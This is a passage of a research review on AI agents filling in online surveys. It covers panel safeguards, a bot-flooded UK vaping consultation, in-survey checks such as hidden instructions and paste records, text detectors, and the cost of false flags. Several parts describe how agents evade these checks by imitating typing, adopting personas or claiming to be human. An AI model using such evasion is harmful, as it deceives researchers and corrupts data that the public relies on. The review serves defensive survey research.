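Westwood and Samuel Frederick published their own reply to Van der Stigchel and colleagues in PNAS, whose title called AI contamination "real and substantial". Zhang and colleagues describe it as a one-platform audit that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI. Sehgal and colleagues give its rate as 4.4% and treat it as a measure of AI assistance. That seems right, because a person who pastes from a chatbot can be flagged in the same way as an agent. The 4.4% is credible as a rate of AI-assisted answers, but it is not evidence that 4.4% of respondents were AI agents.

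Rothschild and colleagues sent PNAS their critical letter on 27 February 2026, nine days after Van der Stigchel and colleagues' letter appeared. They complained that Westwood and Frederick had not provided their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. They also saw no sign that the pair had first used the standard methods for discouraging chatbot use, and thought the reported rate was probably higher than a typical researcher would see. The point about deterrents is reasonable, but Asher and colleagues found a rate of about 9% even with them.

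The letter is only partly justified in complaining that Westwood's original paper "withholds its code", which it says prevents anyone from independently validating the central claims. Westwood withheld only the scripts that enter the answers into Qualtrics, and he invited researchers to contact him about access. Other people can therefore check how well the agent answers questions, and Zhang and colleagues adapted his instructions for their own agents.

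Without the scripts, they can't check whether his imitation typing and mouse movements would fool a platform, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Gordon also signed the letter, and outsiders can't inspect his employer's detector either.

### Why cheap agents have not taken over

Westwood estimated that his agent could complete a typical survey, which pays $1.50, for about $0.05. If there were no other costs, agents should have overrun survey panels by now, but he does not claim that they have.

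An agent also needs a panel account, which can be hard to get. According to Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, someone running an agent on its panel would need a phone number with a major US carrier, personal details that match public records, and a location and answers that stay consistent from survey to survey. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* that the company uses "bank-grade ID verification". Gordon says platforms like Prolific also allow only one account per person, limit the flow of surveys, and ban anyone they catch, who then loses their earnings.

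These companies are advertising their own products, but Zhang and colleagues independently looked at how the platforms with low failure rates enrol people. They concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

Such obstacles can turn a fraudster's profit into a loss. Suppose a fraudster pays $50 for a verified account and makes a profit of $1.45 on each survey. The account must complete 35 surveys to break even, but the panel decides how many it receives. If the panel closes the account after 20, the fraudster loses $21.

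A real member who occasionally uses a chatbot is much less likely to lose pay. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for other submissions. Even when the instructions explicitly banned AI, researchers paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions they had decided on.

Cost is also a poor defence against anyone who isn't trying to make money from surveys. Zhang and colleagues consider their agent too slow and expensive to be profitable, and at $6.23 a response it would lose money on a survey that pays $1. But 30 responses, enough to erase a 2-point lead in a poll of 1,500, would cost about $187. A political campaign or a foreign government would find it harder to get the accounts than to pay for the responses.

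An openly advertised survey may not require an account. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that began in September 2025 and expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in its first three weeks, then the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

Public consultations are open in the same way. In October 2023 the UK government asked for views on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that 76% of the responses came from bots, based on the health department's flagging of 90,835 out of 118,756. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over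 99.9% of that group opposed the restrictions. Counting every response would have shown 81.3% of respondents against the restrictions, but 79.6% of the responses the department accepted as genuine were in favour. The government counted only the nearly 28,000 remaining responses, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation*.

The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who wrote the study, could not establish who was responsible and did not identify the technology. They also could not verify the classification because the department did not disclose its detection methods. The flagged responses contained no written answers, and many were duplicates sent at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses. An ordinary script could have done this in 2023. A language model could have varied the answers and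 added written comments, which would have made the responses harder to spot by removing two of these signs.

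## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Researchers can check for AI within the survey, ask participants not to use it, or control who can take part. Most testing so far has been on checks within the survey, which are also the cheapest to add.

### Checks inside the survey

In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agent set-ups each take the same survey 40 times, and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific. The survey asked for five words or phrases that come to mind about AI, a few ratings and a short written explanation. Three set-ups paired a downloadable model with a free browser extension, two used the same extension with a commercial model, and four were closed commercial products.

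| Type of check | Set-ups caught on every run | Set-ups never caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (six versions) | 5 | 3 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 2 | 3 |
| Record of pasting | 2 | 7 |
| Hidden checkbox | 1 | 0 |
| Visual illusion | 0 | 2 |
| Asking whether the respondent used AI | 0 | 6 |
| Cloudflare, a service that blocks automated traffic | 0 | 9 |

Each of the nine set-ups failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. One of the hidden instructions caught all 200 runs that used the browser extension, reCAPTCHA caught all 80 runs of two of the commercial products, and the record of pasting caught all 80 runs of the other two. A researcher who used all three checks would have caught every run.

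That perfect score probably won't last. All five set-ups that obeyed the hidden instruction used the same extension, so the result may depend on how that extension reads a page, and an update could change that. Rilla and colleagues also didn't adapt any agent to the checks. The one agent that Zhang and colleagues failed to detect came from a designer who knew their tests, so they advise researchers to keep varying the tests.

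Results for visual puzzles vary widely between tests. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (Anders, Buder and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing two circles that differ in size, arranged like a famous illusion in which equal circles look different. Agents wrongly answer that the circles are equal. In Rilla and colleagues' test, an item of this type caught each set-up at most 43% of the time. Prolific reports that no agent passed all three of its own visual puzzles, but that 29% of people failed (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*).

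Running costs may not be enough to keep agents out of paid surveys. The set-ups with downloadable models had no usage fees, so their only costs were electricity and a computer with a powerful graphics card. The other set-ups cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. People earned £0.75 for the same survey, so the most expensive agent would have lost money, but several of the others could have made a profit if they had accounts and escaped detection.

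### Can written answers give an agent away?

Rilla and colleagues found that open-ended answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between the agents' average and the human average. The median distance was about 21 for the downloadable models and 16 for the closed products. Part of the advantage over timing may come from the measure, because the distance adds up over all the numbers that describe an answer, and describing a text takes far more numbers than describing a response time.

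A measure on which agents and people differ on average may also fail to show which respondents are agents. Suppose that people's scores follow a bell curve, and that agents' scores follow a curve of the same width centred one standard deviation higher. A cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of people would catch only about 26% of the agents.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tests detection on individual respondents. The researchers used three surveys from before 2020, so they could be confident that people had written the answers, and generated AI versions in several ways. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random AI submission as more suspicious than a random human one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

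The best existing text detector scored between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the survey, when a model simply answered each question, and between 0.64 and 0.74 when the model only polished a person's own answer. The best existing detectors averaged only 0.61 when an agent imitated a real participant. For this test, a language model first wrote a profile of the participant, including their writing style, command of English and usual answer length, and the agent then completed the survey as that person. This is a demanding test, since a fraudster usually won't have a real participant's answers to imitate, but Westwood's agent also varied its writing to suit a persona.

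Wang and colleagues did better by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Agents answered more of the optional questions than people did, and their answers varied less in length. A simple detector that compared such habits with those of five known human respondents had an average AUROC of 0.75. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of people, it caught 27.7% of AI submissions, while the best existing detectors caught 12.0%. These results are close to the bell-curve example, in which the AUROC would be 0.76. The method needs several written answers from each person, and its average AUROC fell to 0.655 when the researchers removed half the open-ended questions.

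NORC reports much better results for a detector it built specifically for surveys. It trained the detector on answers that its panel members and several language models gave to the same questions. *Detecting AI Responses in Survey Data* (Sepulvado, 2025) puts both precision (the share of flagged answers that are AI) and recall (the share of AI answers that are flagged) above 99%. General-purpose detectors were about 50–75% accurate. But the announcement describes answers from AI assistants, which sounds more like Wang and colleagues' easiest case than an agent imitating a particular person. NORC's staff also consider other evidence before they remove a response.

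### Asking people not to use AI

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested several ways to discourage chatbot use in a survey about drones and privacy. The survey ran in July and August 2025 with 250 people, in five groups of about 50. The study counted someone as a probable AI user if they admitted it or showed a suspicious pattern of pasting, such as pasting at least once for every open-ended question. This mostly measures AI-assisted answers rather than AI agents.

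| Platform | Version of the survey | Probable AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, with pasting blocked | at least 27.5% |

The choice of platform mattered far more than any change the researchers made to the survey. Asking people not to use AI may have worked, but the study was too small to show it. Each group had about 50 people, so the 8% on Prolific was four people, and even a fall from four to zero is not statistically significant.

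Blocking paste on Mechanical Turk probably reduced AI use, but the figures with and without the block aren't directly comparable, because the block removed the main sign of AI use and Xu and Malkin had to judge those responses by hand. The data did not improve. In the group with pasting blocked, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Also, 13.7% of responses arrived without any keystroke data, which suggests that some participants had disabled the survey's tracking. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing people to paste and recording when they do.

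Records of pasting also need careful interpretation. Of the 199 participants for whom pasting was not blocked, 61 copied or pasted at least once, but only 46 met the definition of a probable AI user. Excluding everyone who had ever copied or pasted would therefore have removed at least 15 people whom the researchers did not suspect of using AI.

Requests had a clearer effect on some commercial agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran browser agents based on Claude, Gemini and Perplexity through the survey. Gemini refused every time. Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version and none of 30 when the survey asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's completions fell from 21 to 7. Across all versions, the agents admitted to using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

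Rilla and colleagues found that agents rarely admitted to being AI, but the researchers had instructed them to identify as human. A request and a direct question may therefore stop a panel member who casually hands a survey to a commercial agent, but they are a poor defence against someone who sets out to deceive.

People also have little reason to obey a rule when researchers nearly always pay for AI-assisted work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which surveyed researchers who collect data from people online, concludes that warnings are necessary but not enough. It suggests admitting only people on phones, where switching to a chatbot and copying text is more awkward, but notes that built-in AI assistants may erode this advantage. Rilla and colleagues caution against overdoing warnings in their earlier paper on LLM pollution, because too much emphasis on AI can make participants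 suspicious and change how they behave.

### Controlling who takes part

Westwood thinks that researchers who rely on questions and behaviour to catch AI are "fighting a losing battle". He wants them to start by demanding information from the companies that supply respondents:

- how often the panel rechecks its members' identity and engagement
- how many surveys a member may take per day or week
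- how many surveys each respondent has taken in the last 1, 7 and 30 days
- how each respondent has done on quality checks, and whether anyone has reported them for using AI
- whether the respondent is answering from the place where they registered, and whether they are using a VPN, which can hide their location

Westwood would treat a panel that can't or won't answer as high-risk. Disclosure costs little, but its value depends on the detail. Verasight published a response to all five points but did not say how many surveys a member may take or how many members fail its checks. Researchers therefore couldn't use the response to compare Verasight with another panel. Westwood also wants panels to audit their members aggressively and publish the results.

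Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts. Westwood compares them with the checks that confirm an Uber driver's identity or the age of a visitor to an adult website. Identity checks raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive topics, where people may be less honest if they have just shown identification. They also don't confirm that the person who starts the survey is the one who finishes it.

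Secure survey software could take over the whole screen, as some exam software does, and block AI tools. Westwood considers this "likely a non-starter" because many people take surveys on their phones, where such software is impractical. This defence therefore conflicts with the idea of admitting only phone users. Xu and Malkin are more favourable and suggest that platforms used by academics offer locked-down browsers. They would require participants to record their screens only as a last resort, because recording is so invasive.

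Researchers can also watch people answer. In their earlier paper, Rilla and colleagues say that live video sessions with spoken answers give the strongest verification but need many more staff. At 15 minutes each, 1,500 interviews would take 375 hours, not counting scheduling and analysis.

Westwood also suggests using a probability sample, such as one drawn from postal addresses. The main drawback is the price. Paying 1,500 respondents would cost $16,500 at Pew's average of $11 per survey, compared with $2,250 at the $1.50 Westwood cites as typical. The $16,500 does not include the cost of finding and inviting people. Researchers could also recruit from a voter file, a database of registered voters, but this misses many people who aren't registered.

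Face-to-face interviews would prevent an agent from answering in a person's place, but interviewers need time and often have to travel. Westwood also mentions student samples and administrative records, but students differ from the general public in age and education, and administrative records rarely contain opinions.

### What screening did to a real poll

Checking volunteers against a voter file after they join is much cheaper than recruiting from one. Mercer compared the voter-file check with two other ways of screening the 11,114 adults whom Pew surveyed in November 2024. One was a set of four trap questions designed to catch impossible claims. The other was CloudResearch's Sentry, a prescreening system that asked a few questions before the survey and checked the respondent's device and location. For the voter-file check, respondents had to give their name and address, and Mercer removed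 anyone without a matching record.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Poor answers to the open-ended question | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average effect of answer order, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

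Almost nobody should truthfully say yes to 10 of the 15 questions, and the order of the answer options should make little difference to what attentive people choose. By these measures, trap questions and prescreening improved the data about equally, although prescreening removed more than two and a half times as many people. Many of the extra people may have been answering honestly, but Mercer had no way to count them.

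The voter-file match made the data worse because it mostly removed good respondents. About half the sample declined to give contact details, and only 3% of this group said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details, possibly somebody else's, that matched a voter record. A person running an AI agent could do the same, so a match is weak evidence of who is answering.

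All three methods moved the estimate of the presidential vote further from the actual result, which Trump won by about 2 points. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus answers for Trump had partly offset this. Removing bogus answers therefore may not improve an estimate, because the people who remain may still differ from the public.

Mercer's study shows little about how well these methods catch AI, because so few answers appeared to be AI-written. Trap questions did not catch Westwood's agent.

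### The cost to real people

Even a test that rarely makes mistakes can flag more people than agents when agents are rare. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 respondents are AI, and that a test catches them all but wrongly flags 2.4% of people, the rate for Zhang and colleagues' five tests together. It flags 10 agents and 990 × 0.024, or about 24, people. About 24 of the 34 flagged respondents are therefore human. The same test looks much better when AI is more common:

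| Share of respondents who are AI | Agents flagged | People flagged | Share of those flagged who are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 24 | 70% |
| 5% | 50 | 23 | 31% |
| 10% | 100 | 22 | 18% |

The 2.4% false-positive rate comes from five people out of 211, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8% to 5.4%. In the first row, that would mean wrongly flagging between 8 and 54 people. Wang and colleagues' detector, with its cutoff at 5%, would flag about 50 people in the same sample and catch only three of the ten agents.

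More checks catch more agents but also give each person more chances to fail. Researchers could protect people who fail a single check by removing only respondents who fail at least two, but this could miss agents that reliably fail only one. In Rilla and colleagues' test, the check for pasting caught Perplexity's agent in every run, while no other check caught it in more than 18% of runs.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the researcher responds. Excluding 24 people from a sample of 1,000 barely affects its precision, and the researcher can analyse the data with and without them. But a person who is wrongly flagged can lose their payment or even their account. Xu and Malkin avoided this by paying everyone, including those they suspected.

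False alarms also affect some groups more than others. Westwood warns that harder language and logic puzzles may exclude people with less education and non-native English speakers. Anders and colleagues point out that restrictions on copying and pasting can hinder people who use assistive technology, such as some disabled participants. They add that some protections don't work on every device, which can exclude people without a compatible one. If these groups hold different opinions from everyone else, removing them biases the survey even if no agents remain in it.

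But a high failure rate in one group doesn't prove that a check is unfair to that group. In Mercer's data, people who said they were Hispanic were 22 points more likely than white respondents to fail the trap questions. He attributes this to bogus respondents who claim to be Hispanic, many of them probably falsely. To tell whether a check is unfair or is catching bogus respondents, researchers would have to test it on people whose background they had confirmed. They would need far more people than Zhang and colleagues' 211 to get a reliable rate for each group.
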